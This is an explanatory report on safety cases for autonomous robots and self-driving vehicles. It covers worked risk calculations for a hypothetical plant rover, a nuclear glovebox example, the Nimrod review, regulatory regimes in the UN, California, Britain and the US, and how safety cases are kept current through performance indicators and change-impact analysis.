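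Verbal and numerical estimates of likelihood can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

One of their formulas shows what a number can do for the rover. Let *P* be the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*₁ the risk if it is, and *R*₂ the risk if it is not. The overall risk is

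*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Suppose the engineers are 99% confident in their argument about the guard. If they are right, the rover injures one person per million hours. If they are wrong and the guard protects nobody, it injures 500. The expected number of injuries per million hours is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500, or about 6, and 5 of those come from the chance that the argument is wrong. To reduce that 5 to less than 1, the engineers would need to be more than 99.8% confident, and nobody can tell 99% from 99.8% by judgement.

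The company should therefore not offer an overall percentage as evidence that the rover is safe enough. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows what to work on next month, which here is the guard's independence from navigation.

### A robot in a glovebox

A published example from the nuclear industry shows how much work the York pattern takes. A glovebox is a sealed container in which technicians handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case for a glovebox in which two robot arms would do this work. The box and arms exist, but the AI that would identify samples and decide how to move, cut and pack them was hypothetical. The team prepared the case for a "regulatory sandbox", in which ONR and the Environment Agency explored with industry how one might justify such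 a system.

The team analysed the arm's decisions as the guidance recommends. In one hazardous scenario, the arm is carrying an object and continues along its path even though its own mounting frame is in the way. The collision could damage the frame and breach the box, so the arm must keep a safe distance from the frame. In another, the arm grips a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could spread contamination. The arm must therefore ensure it has the correct tool before it grips anything.

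Mulvana and colleagues cut their analysis to four tasks because the full range produced too many scenarios, even in a sealed box with controlled lighting. The project was about 40% complete when they described it. They expected an AI safety case to roughly double the time a company spends on safety assurance, at least at first. They also found that ordinary pre-programmed behaviour could easily replace many of the autonomous decisions, which may be the most useful result for a company that wants a simpler case.

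The argument was weakest on completeness. The guidance asks engineers to validate their list of hazardous scenarios but, according to Mulvana and colleagues, does not explain how to show that they have considered all the relevant conditions. The team relied on peer review for this. Two of its members also helped write the guidance, so the project is a good source of practical lessons but not an independent test of the method.

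The sandbox discussions shifted the safety claim from the AI to the container. ONR and the Environment Agency report in *Regulators' Pioneer Fund* that participants did not think a numerical claim could be made for an AI component at the time. Participants identified the key change as a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. With such a container, the argument about a breach no longer depends on whether the AI recognises the mounting frame. These findings came from discussions and are not formal regulatory positions.

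A reviewer who took the same view of numbers would reject the rover's figure of 1 miss in 10,000. The guard would then have to meet the target alone, failing in at most 2 in 10 million encounters, which a scanner is unlikely to achieve. The simplest solution, equivalent to the stronger wall, would be a rover too light and slow to hurt anyone it touches.

By April 2026 the position had changed only slightly. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises commissioned research that found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. However, ONR saw signs that companies may be able to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications if they design the surrounding system suitably.

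### How the Nimrod case failed

A trained crew and a safety case did not prevent the 2006 fire on the Nimrod aircraft. Haddon-Cave explained in a 2017 speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case, and QinetiQ had an independent role.

The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concludes that this assumption reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. He calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

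Thirty years of flights without a fire were evidence of safety, but they did not rule out fuel reaching a hot pipe, so they were a poor reason to stop looking for hazards. Someone trying to argue that the aircraft would catch fire would have looked for places where fuel and heat could meet. A rover company could also stop looking for hazards after a few years without an incident, and it would have no crew on board to notice a smell of fuel.

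Critics and supporters of safety cases draw different lessons from the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, and he blamed the way people had produced this one. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* leaves out this important part of his conclusion when it claims that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor.

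### Do safety cases invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is deeper and has criticised safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). As Hawkins summarises her criticism, people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it is not. This confirmation bias gets worse if they write the case after the design is finished, when they can no longer change much and the company wants permission to operate.

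Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

Supporters of safety cases have answered these criticisms. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the idea that engineers always write safety cases at the end, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hawkins's answer is to look for challenges at every level of the argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) similarly recommends that engineers seek counter-evidence, particularly for claims they write down before having any support for them.

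In the 2014 mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin replied by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator do not suffer from it badly. His point is fair, because anyone who reviews a colleague's design may want it to pass, whatever form the paperwork takes. But he assumed that these engineers are largely free of bias and offered no evidence for that.

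Leveson is probably right about the danger of bias, but companies would not necessarily be safer without safety cases. Complying with a list of rules can also become a paperwork exercise, and for a new kind of robot the rules may not cover the hazard at all. The better remedy is to give someone outside the design team the job of refuting the argument, with enough time to do it and the authority to delay the launch.

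### Testing the reviewers

Nobody knows how well such remedies work. Habli and colleagues describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews. Controlled comparisons are difficult because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to assure the same system twice.

Research on reviewers has the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby mention several experiments, surveys and interviews on people's opinions and experiences of evaluating safety cases. Few participants were enthusiastic about numerical methods, and some doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced judgement to a number. These opinions are useful, but they do not show how many dangerous flaws a reviewer finds.

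A company can measure that for itself by planting flaws in a copy of its safety case. Suppose the rover's engineers plant 20, such as a braking test on the wrong floor or a guard that shares a power supply with navigation. If the reviewers find 15 of these and 6 genuine flaws, they have found three-quarters of the planted ones. If genuine flaws are equally easy to find, there are about

6 ÷ 0.75 = 8

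in total, and two remain. Genuine flaws are often harder to find than planted ones, so the true number may well be higher. The exercise would still expose a review team that signs whatever it receives.

The same test would be useful for large language models, which ONR is trying out as assistants in its regulatory work. A model could draft a complete-looking argument for the rover in minutes, before anyone had thought about fitters kneeling at valves. That might repeat the Nimrod's problem faster. Habli and colleagues point out that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, and that automation might remove this benefit.

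It seems safer to have people write the argument and ask the model for defeaters. A foolish objection wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a good one might prevent an injury. But reviewers may become less careful if they think the model has already checked everything. To check for this, the company could have them look for the 20 planted flaws with and without the model's help, using a new set of flaws or a different team each time.

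## Getting the case approved by a regulator

Unlike a company's own reviewers, a regulator can delay a launch without the managers' agreement. Whether a regulator examines the safety case at all depends on the robot and where it works. The table compares five sets of rules. A type approval covers every vehicle of one design, and a site licensee is a company licensed to run a nuclear site.

| Rules | Who makes the case | Who checks it | What the checker can do |
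|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Vehicle manufacturer | A national type approval authority | Refuse the type approval |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Vehicle manufacturer | An assessor that the country designates | Depends on the country's own law |
| California | Vehicle manufacturer | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Refuse a permit, or limit what it allows |
| British nuclear sites | Site licensee | The licensee's own reviewers, and ONR for significant changes | Withhold consent |
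| British industrial machinery | The law asks for a technical file and a workplace risk assessment instead | Usually nobody outside before the machine is in use | Ban its use afterwards |

### The UN rules for self-driving vehicles

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted both sets of rules on 24 June 2026. China, Japan, Europe and the United States voted in favour, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

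There are two sets of rules because countries regulate vehicles differently. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that accept one another's type approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and should take effect in early 2027. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country should start adopting some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. China based its own mandatory standard on the draft and added more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

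The UN rules require a manufacturer to have a safety management system for finding and controlling hazards throughout the life of the driving system. UN News reports that auditors examine this system, and that the manufacturer's test environments, including its simulators, must meet credibility criteria. The manufacturer tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and uses the results in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. After approval, it must monitor its vehicles and report how they perform.

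An audit of the management system can show whether a company is likely to produce reliable evidence, but only if the auditors check more than the documents. Uber had a written rule against phone use by its test operators, which would have satisfied an auditor who only read it. Watching an hour of recordings of the operators might have raised doubts about whether they followed it.

The authority or assessor then reviews the safety case. According to Sidley, the draft also lets the reviewer ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Fixed tests play a smaller part than in most vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict test methods with pass marks.

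Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper from September 2026 that found that some requirements lack assessment provisions and some assessment provisions match no requirement. Where the provisions are missing, two authorities could check the same requirement very differently, and other countries would still have to accept the more lenient approval. Official guidance should help, but it is not planned to be adopted until March 2027, and the group that will draft amendments has until January 2029.

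That group has several harder questions to consider. Japan has asked it to consider end-to-end driving systems, because assessors can see little of how a single AI model reaches a decision and may be unable to reproduce a failure. Another British paper discusses approving a driving system separately from the car. The supplier could then go through one assessment instead of one for every car model. But the supplier and the carmaker might withhold information from each other, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible.

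Carmakers and suppliers are also resisting a proposal that the same authority should certify a company's management system and approve its vehicles. They expect that companies using several authorities would need to have the same management system approved two or three times. They are probably right about the extra work, but an authority that had done the audit itself would have a better idea of how far to trust the company's evidence.

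### California's 14 areas

California requires a manufacturer to get permits before it tests or deploys self-driving vehicles on public roads. New rules, approved on 28 April 2026, make a safety case part of the application. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the case must show that the company's engineering ensures the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

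The company submits a "comprehensive description" of this argument. The description must cover the company's evidence on malfunctions, hazards that arise when nothing is broken, AI, cybersecurity and daily operation. It must also address the 14 areas below. Those marked with an asterisk apply only to driverless testing and deployment.

| Area | Examples of what the description covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Use case | Intended service, expected fleet size, likely hazards |
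| 2. Operational design domain* | Conditions in which the vehicle drives itself |
| 3. Non-proprietary aspects of system design | How the main parts work together |
| 4. Vehicle integration | Changes to the original vehicle and their effect on its safety features |
| 5. Validation and verification testing | How the company tests the system and deals with failed tests |
| 6. Safety-relevant human–machine interactions | How the vehicle communicates with people |
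| 7. Safety management systems | Policy, risk management, and examples of incidents the company dealt with |
| 8. Fleet operations and maintenance | Inspections, damage, return to service |
| 9. Remote operations* | When the vehicle asks for help, response times, delays, training |
| 10. Incident response and analysis | Exercises, investigations, root causes |
| 11. Post-crash response and data | Help for the people involved, collection of crash data |
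| 12. First responder interactions* | How the vehicle and company deal with emergency crews |
| 13. Cybersecurity | Security goals and methods |
| 14. Misuse mitigation* | Guidance for passengers, and the vehicle's response to misuse |

A company may leave an area out if it explains why the area does not apply. It also has a lot of freedom within most areas, because the details are compulsory mainly for management, remote operation, incidents and crashes. For example, the description of remote operations "shall" include the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the assistant, and the tests showing that the service can cope with them. But the description of testing only "may" include how the company looks for unsafe scenarios that nobody has identified yet, which is one of the hardest parts of a safety case for a robot.

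### Permits in stages

In California, before testing on public roads, a company must test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble each operating domain and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It then tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and applies to deploy. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum mileage for each testing stage.

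| Vehicle | With a safety driver | Driverless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 miles | 50,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
| Heavy | 500,000 miles | 500,000 miles | 1,000,000 miles |

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows a truck company to drive up to 400,000 miles of each of the two stages outside the state if it gives California the same reports about those miles. At least 200,000 of its million miles must therefore be in California. The minimum for low-speed vehicles is 10,000 miles.

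Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete a 50,000-mile stage in 50 days. Those miles produce records the DMV can examine, but they cannot show that fatal crashes are rare. An application to deploy driverless cars must include the past year's crash reports, hard-braking events and cases in which a car got stuck in a traffic lane. The company also certifies that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the operating domain.

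The DMV may ask for more information and consult outside experts. A company cannot deploy until the DMV approves its application, and the DMV can still limit the size of the fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. These limits are useful because a regulator that could only cancel the whole permit might hesitate to act on a problem confined to freeways. A robotaxi company also has to satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements have not changed, according to Inside Global Tech.

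### What the state told its critics

The California DMV took comments on the rules in three rounds between April 2025 and February 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the changes that followed.

An earlier version of the DMV's text referred to a "completed" safety case and to "compliance with" standards. The DMV deleted both phrases after objections, reasoning that a company has to keep refining its safety case while the system is in use and that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. Companies must instead state which standards, methods and best practices they used.

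The DMV also clarified that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, not submit all of the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". This is understandable for a motor vehicle department, but it makes some mistakes almost impossible to find. For example, only someone with the full list of SMIRK's 25 tests could notice the missing combinations of pedestrian and walking direction.

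The companies argued that reporting every time a test driver switched off the automation was burdensome and mixed routine decisions with real problems. The DMV agreed that these counts gave little insight into safety. Companies now report the cases in which a driver took over because the system had failed or degraded. This measure is more relevant, but the company has to judge which takeovers count.

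The DMV dropped its demand for a list of every route trucks would use, which companies said they could not keep up to date as they grew. However, it kept heavy trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless they are on a direct route to somewhere like a depot, because homes and schools make such roads complicated.

### Who owns the case on a nuclear site

In Britain, ONR licenses the company that runs a nuclear site under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and attaches 36 standard conditions to the licence. There is no special licence for robots. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. Condition 22 requires it to control any change to existing plant that may affect safety, which would normally include adding an inspection robot to an existing building.

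The licensee grades the change by its importance for safety. It can probably use its own procedures to approve the safety case for a small robot that photographs an almost empty room. The case for a robot that handles plutonium would need much more independent review, including advice from the site's nuclear safety committee, and ONR can forbid work to start or move to the next stage without its consent.

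The robot's manufacturer supplies evidence, but the licensee owns the safety case and has to understand it. This makes sense because the licensee controls the building as well as the robot, so it can make changes that a robot supplier can't, such as ordering a stronger glovebox. A carmaker doesn't have this control over the roads its cars use, such as the streets of San Francisco.

The arrangement is weaker where a robot depends on a learned component, because the licensee may know its building thoroughly but very little about how the supplier trained the network. It therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the training records and test results, and staff who can interpret them. Otherwise it could repeat the RAF's mistake with the Nimrod.

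### The rover may need no approval at all

Approval requirements for industrial machinery are much less demanding. Under Britain's Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, a manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, declares that the machine meets the essential safety requirements and marks it accordingly. For most machines, no outside body has to examine the file before sale. The employer must then assess the risks in its own workplace, and the Health and Safety Executive can prohibit the use of a dangerous machine.

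The 2008 regulations require an outside examination for some products unless the manufacturer fully follows designated standards. These products include logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, when sold as separate safety components. The laser scanner in the rover's guard could therefore get more outside scrutiny than the rover itself. That is reasonable as long as the safety claim depends mainly on the guard, but nobody outside the company would have to check whether the guard and the navigation system share a weakness.

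The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to replace the older directive in January 2027, requires an outside assessment of machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Companies will probably argue about whether that wording covers a network that stops learning before they sell the machine.

The rover's company could therefore put it to work in an ordinary British plant without any regulator having read its safety case. It would still be wise to write one, because after an injury the company might have to prove that it had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, and reconstructing the argument then would be much harder.

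### Britain's draft principles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, British ministers will use a Statement of Safety Principles to decide whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle and to judge how authorised vehicles perform on the road. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, so that someone is accountable when no driver can be.

The government published its draft on 17 June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft shows developers what kind of behaviour their safety cases will have to support, but it is not yet a basis for authorisation. Developers who design to it now should expect to revisit the parts that respondents disputed, such as how to measure whether a car drives as well as a competent and careful person.

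### American federal rules

The United States voted for the UN rules, but its own law makes them awkward to adopt. American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards instead of waiting for a regulator to approve them. NHTSA explains that such a standard must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", and that its tests must let a manufacturer make sure that a vehicle complies. Unlike a limit on braking distance, a requirement that an argument be convincing does not fit this description.

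NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had started work on performance requirements for automated driving, which should lead to one or more federal standards. But the rules it has proposed since then mostly remove obstacles. For example, vehicles without driving controls would no longer need windscreen wipers or a display that shows the selected gear.

For now, exemptions come closest to a federal approval. A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet an existing standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, can apply for permission to sell or operate it. One possible ground for an exemption requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA used to set fixed conditions for the vehicle's whole life. It now authorises what the system can currently do and changes the conditions as the system develops, much as California does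 with permits. Vehicles that meet every existing standard do not need an exemption, regardless of how well they drive themselves.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Congress may change the system more radically. A draft House bill would require manufacturers to send NHTSA a safety case but let them certify it themselves, Smart Cities Dive reported after a hearing in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that in February a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles. A law that let manufacturers certify their own cases and also overrode California's permits would remove the only outside approval that many American robotaxis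 need.

A separate transport bill would create the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles that cross state lines. It passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the House committee responsible for other autonomous vehicles would agree on a bill, or whether the Senate would take up the subject in this Congress.

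### Why regulators avoid fixed pass marks

Most regulators of self-driving cars have decided that tests alone are not enough, although a fixed test has practical advantages. Everyone knows the rule beforehand, a small company can plan for it, and a regulator doesn't need machine learning experts to interpret the result.

Regulators avoid relying on prescriptive requirements alone mainly because autonomous systems are too varied and complicated. The UN rules are meant to apply to any technology, and Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes them as a response to new kinds of risk that need new regulatory tools. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles keep performance requirements and tests but add the manufacturer's own documentation because the systems are complex. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) told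 NHTSA that it also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

Fixed tests also work poorly for learned components, because developers could train a car to pass 50 published scenarios without making it much safer in other situations. Keeping the scenarios secret would help for a while, but developers would know many of them after a few failures.

These are good reasons not to rely on fixed tests alone, but they don't justify having none. A car that cannot stop for a dummy on a dry, empty track should fail, regardless of its safety case. The European combination of a few required tests with a broader argument seems better than either by itself, and it would give NHTSA something objective to put into a standard.

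### Nobody defines "unreasonable risk"

The UN and Californian rules both forbid unreasonable risk, but neither sets a numerical limit, and the term is hard to define. A proposal for the UN guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk. The proposal identifies the two quantities to assess but leaves open what level of either is unreasonable.

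Vague legal standards can work if their meaning is developed in practice, as British courts and inspectors have done for "reasonably practicable" over more than 75 years. American cases about "unreasonable risk" have mostly concerned defective parts, so they offer little guidance on how often a driverless car may misjudge a cyclist. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, rightly calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

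Until the term has a clearer meaning, manufacturers have a reason to seek the most lenient authority, because its approval under Regulation No. 185 also counts in other countries. Only the authority that grants the approval has to meet the competence requirements, as a British delegate explained in reply to a Swiss question. A country that receives the cars may therefore have nobody able to question the decision. A company can reduce the problem by stating its own numerical target in the safety case, as the rover's company does, so that the authority has a specific figure to accept or reject.

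### The assessor depends on the company

In all these systems, most of the evidence comes from the company seeking approval. This is hard to avoid, because only the company has the training data, the simulator and the test fleet. In type approval, the manufacturer usually also pays the organisation that does the official tests.

A regulator cannot repeat all the tests, but it can check a sample. Suppose a manufacturer submits results from thousands of simulated encounters and the regulator picks 30 at random to stage on a track. If 1 in 10 of the simulated results is wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong result is

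1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 1 in 100 of the manufacturer's predictions is wrong, the chance of finding an error in 30 encounters falls to 26%. Thirty encounters provide almost no information about how often the car will injure someone, but they are a good test of whether the manufacturer's evidence is broadly accurate. The regulator has to choose the encounters itself, and only after the manufacturer has submitted its predictions.

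Reports from vehicles in use provide another check. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. The agency says its follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. These figures cover driver-assistance systems as well as self-driving cars. The companies write the reports, but a crash often leaves a police record, an injured person or a damaged car that somebody else can examine, while the only record of a simulated crash is whatever file the company keeps.

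### Confidential cases

Few people outside the company and the regulator read a safety case. California asks only for the non-proprietary aspects of a system's design, and companies try to keep even their permit applications confidential. In 2022, Waymo sued the state's DMV to withhold parts of an application from a public-records requester, and a judge sided with the company.

Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep safety cases secret. Publishing a full case could help competitors copy a design or help an attacker find a sensor's blind spot. On a nuclear site, it might also reveal where dangerous material is. But secrecy also prevents review by people with no stake in the result, such as outsiders who might spot a mistaken formula if the model were published.

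Secrecy also keeps the term "unreasonable risk" vague for longer. If a regulator refuses to approve a car and nobody learns why, the next manufacturer and the next regulator have no better idea of where the limit is.

A company could publish its safety target, operating domain, main claims, test totals and remaining doubts without revealing how its software works. NHTSA already lets companies that comment on its proposals file a full version in confidence and a redacted one for the public. ONR publishes reports explaining its reasons for major permissions on nuclear sites, although the safety cases themselves mostly stay private. Road regulators could publish similar reports for each approval and refusal, so that pedestrians could at least find out what risk from driverless cars the regulator had accepted on their behalf.

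## Keeping the case true after deployment

A regulator approves a robot as it is on one day, in the surroundings its safety case describes, but the robot and its surroundings later change. Suppose a plant moves a storage rack so that it hides a doorway. A forklift driver soon notices that people now step out from behind the rack, and slows down there. Because the driver adapts, the forklift's safety case stays roughly true even though nobody edits it. An autonomous rover that passes the doorway at 1 m/s would keep doing so until somebody changed its map or software.

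The robot changes too. A forklift usually gets new brakes of the same kind as the old ones, but a robot may get new software every few weeks, and retraining a network can alter its response to any image. People's habits also change. After a few months without an incident, staff may walk closer to the rover than they did during the trial.

A company that relied on injuries to show that its safety case was outdated would find out far too late. Ten rovers that run day and night and exactly meet their illustrative target would injure someone about once every 11 years. Even at ten times that rate, the company would wait more than a year, on average, for the first injury, so it needs measurements that change sooner.

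### Turning assumptions into measurements

UL 4600 calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each one is linked to a claim in the safety case and has a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has reason to doubt the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. The share of patrols that finish on time is useful to managers but is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

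The table gives some possible indicators for a fleet of 10 rovers.

| Assumption or claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each rover meets at most five people an hour | Fixed cameras count the people near it | More than five an hour, averaged over a week |
| The brakes achieve at least 1 m/s² on a wet floor | The rover calculates its deceleration at every stop | Any stop below 1 m/s² |
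| Navigation misses at most 1 person in 10,000 encounters | Staff count the guard's stops for people whom navigation had missed | Nine or more in a month |
| Staff leave the guard switched on | The guard logs when it is off | Any time at all during a patrol |
| The routes match their description | Someone walks them every month with the floor plan | Any difference |

The fixed cameras matter because a rover that fails to detect people would also undercount them.

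The company needs to calculate its threshold for missed people. Ten rovers log 7,200 hours in a 30-day month, so at one miss every 2,000 hours it should expect 3.6 misses. Chance alone will produce nine or more in about 1% of months, so a threshold of nine would give about one false alarm every seven years. But if the miss rate doubled, the count would reach nine in only 30% of months, and the company would take more than three months, on average, to find out. With a threshold of six, it would usually find out within two months but have about two false alarms a year. It could investigate at six and restrict the rovers at nine. Staff also have to review the guard's false stops, which at one every 40 hours come to about 180 a month.

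### When a measurement crosses its threshold

The company should first restrict the robot, then investigate. Suppose the cameras count ten people an hour, more than the safety case claims. They may be counting the same people twice, or the plant may have hired more staff. The engineers may also have made the original count in a quiet month, in which case the claim was never true and they have to recheck whatever else they measured that month.

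Engineers then do a change-impact analysis, tracing the claims that the change affects. In a GSN diagram, they start at the failed assumption and follow the argument up to every claim that depends on it. With ten people an hour, navigation would miss 1,000 people in a million hours instead of 500, so the guard could fail in at most 1 in 1,000 demands instead of 2 in 1,000. An engineer who checked only the navigation part of the diagram would not notice that the guard's limit had halved.

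Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a scheme that would automate much of this work. Engineers label each claim that depends on an assumption about operation and connect it to a run-time monitor. When the monitor detects a breach, software marks the claim "Reopened" and attaches the log. A second kind of monitor tracks a claim's confidence score and reopens the claim if the score falls below a set value, such as 0.95.

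The engineers then collect the reopened claims, incident reports and details of any changes to the robot. An impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. For each invalid or uncertain claim, a plan specifies whether it needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. The order of this work depends on how critical each claim is and on how much new evidence would cost, as estimated during design. When the new evidence is ready, the claim gets a new version number.

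Most of the in-service part did not exist when the team described it in 2025:

| Part of the scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Formal models of the robot before use | Built, for a hypothetical nuclear robot |
| Software that rewrites part of the argument when PRISM's results change | Built |
| Labels that connect claims to monitors and costs | Defined, but engineers insert them by hand |
| Monitors that reopen claims during operation | Proposed |
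| Confidence scores that change with operating data | Proposed |
| Automatic impact analysis and selective renewal of evidence | Proposed |

The order of work is sensible even for a company that tracks everything in a spreadsheet. The confidence scores are the least convincing part, because nobody has shown that such numbers are trustworthy. The scheme also lets engineers restore or adjust a monitor's threshold once they have new evidence, so a company under pressure could silence an alarm by loosening its threshold. Someone outside the team that operates the robot should have to approve any looser threshold.

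### The plant installs glass partitions

Suppose the plant builds offices with glass partitions along two of the rover's six routes. Laser light can pass through clear glass or bounce off it at a shallow angle, and the glass can reflect lamps into the cameras. Someone walking towards a corner behind a partition may therefore be hard for both the navigation system and the guard to detect.

The partitions reopen these claims:

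| Claim | Why the engineers reopen it | What they repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the operating domain is complete | It includes walls but not glass | The description, with a review by site staff |
| The engineers have found the hazardous scenarios | The rover could break a pane, or someone could step out of a new door | The analysis of both routes |
| Navigation misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | Reflections may hide people | Encounters beside the glass, by day and at night |
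| The guard fails in at most 2 of 1,000 demands | Its scanner may misjudge distances | Staged demands beside the glass |
| Shared weaknesses do not push the guard over its limit | One pane can affect both systems | The common-cause analysis; any navigation misses, restaged for the guard |
| The rover meets at most five people an hour | The partitions push people into a narrower aisle | The count, on all six routes |
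| The rover stops where it blocks nobody | There are new doors and escape routes | The map of places where it must not stop |

The braking tests, the proof about stopping distances and the failure rates of the guard's relay remain valid, because glass doesn't change the floor or the electronics.

The tests are manageable for the guard. At one staged demand a minute, 3,000 demands take 50 hours. If the guard never fails, they support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 beside the glass. Navigation is harder. Suppose 1 encounter in 20 now takes place beside a partition. After 3,000 such encounters without a miss, the engineers could claim a miss rate there of at most 1 in 1,000, which might still add

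1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

to the overall rate. That is half of the permitted 1 in 10,000, and the other encounters may already use up nearly all of it.

Meanwhile, the rover can patrol the other four routes once a new count shows that they have not become busier, and a person can read the gauges on the two routes with glass. The rover could return to those two at 0.3 m/s if the engineers fit a touch bumper that sticks out at least 11 cm. At that speed it can stop within the bumper's depth even on a wet floor, and the bumper works equally well beside glass. The rover should not go back to 1 m/s until the engineers have closed the reopened claims.

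A strip of opaque film on the partition at scanner height may be cheaper than many of the tests. The scanner would then detect the partition as a wall, and the cameras could still see people above the strip. The case would now assume that the film stays in place, but a cleaner might peel it off. The rover can check on every patrol that its scanner still detects the strip.

Any monitor might have missed the glass partitions, because if most of the laser light passes through them, the new scans will look much like the old ones, apart from the frames. The plant therefore needs a rule that people must tell the safety engineers before changing anything along the routes. The monthly walk is a way to check whether people follow it.

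### When the software changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield and colleagues, includes a template for changes. A company using the template must argue that the agreed changes are adequate, that it has implemented and deployed them correctly, and that its infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The second claim would be false if 3 of 100 rovers missed an update and nobody noticed. The third might be false if the simulator used to test the update still showed the plant without its new partitions.

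A common remedy for a bad update is to go back to the previous version, but that version may never have been used around the glass. The company should therefore check an old version against the current plant before relying on it as a fallback.

Impact analysis works better for conventional code than for learned components. If engineers change ten lines that control the rover's warning light, they can show which functions use those lines. But if they retrain the camera network on 500 new pictures of people in steam, the network may get worse at recognising people on ladders. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Cârlan and colleagues that found that impact analyses tend to reopen more of the safety case than necessary. After a network is retrained, though, it is probably right to reopen every claim about what it detects.

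Small losses can also add up. Suppose the company accepts an update if tests show that it misses at most 5% more people than the version before. After 13 updates, one every four weeks for a year, the miss rate could be

1.05¹³ ≈ 1.9

times the original, although every update passed. The company should compare each version with the claim in the safety case as well as with its predecessor.

### What companies must report

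The draft UN rules for self-driving vehicles had three levels of reporting, according to Consumer Reports (2026). The draft required manufacturers to give timely notice of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on broader trends. Sidley adds that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. The vehicles must also store safety-related data in a form investigators can retrieve and interpret.

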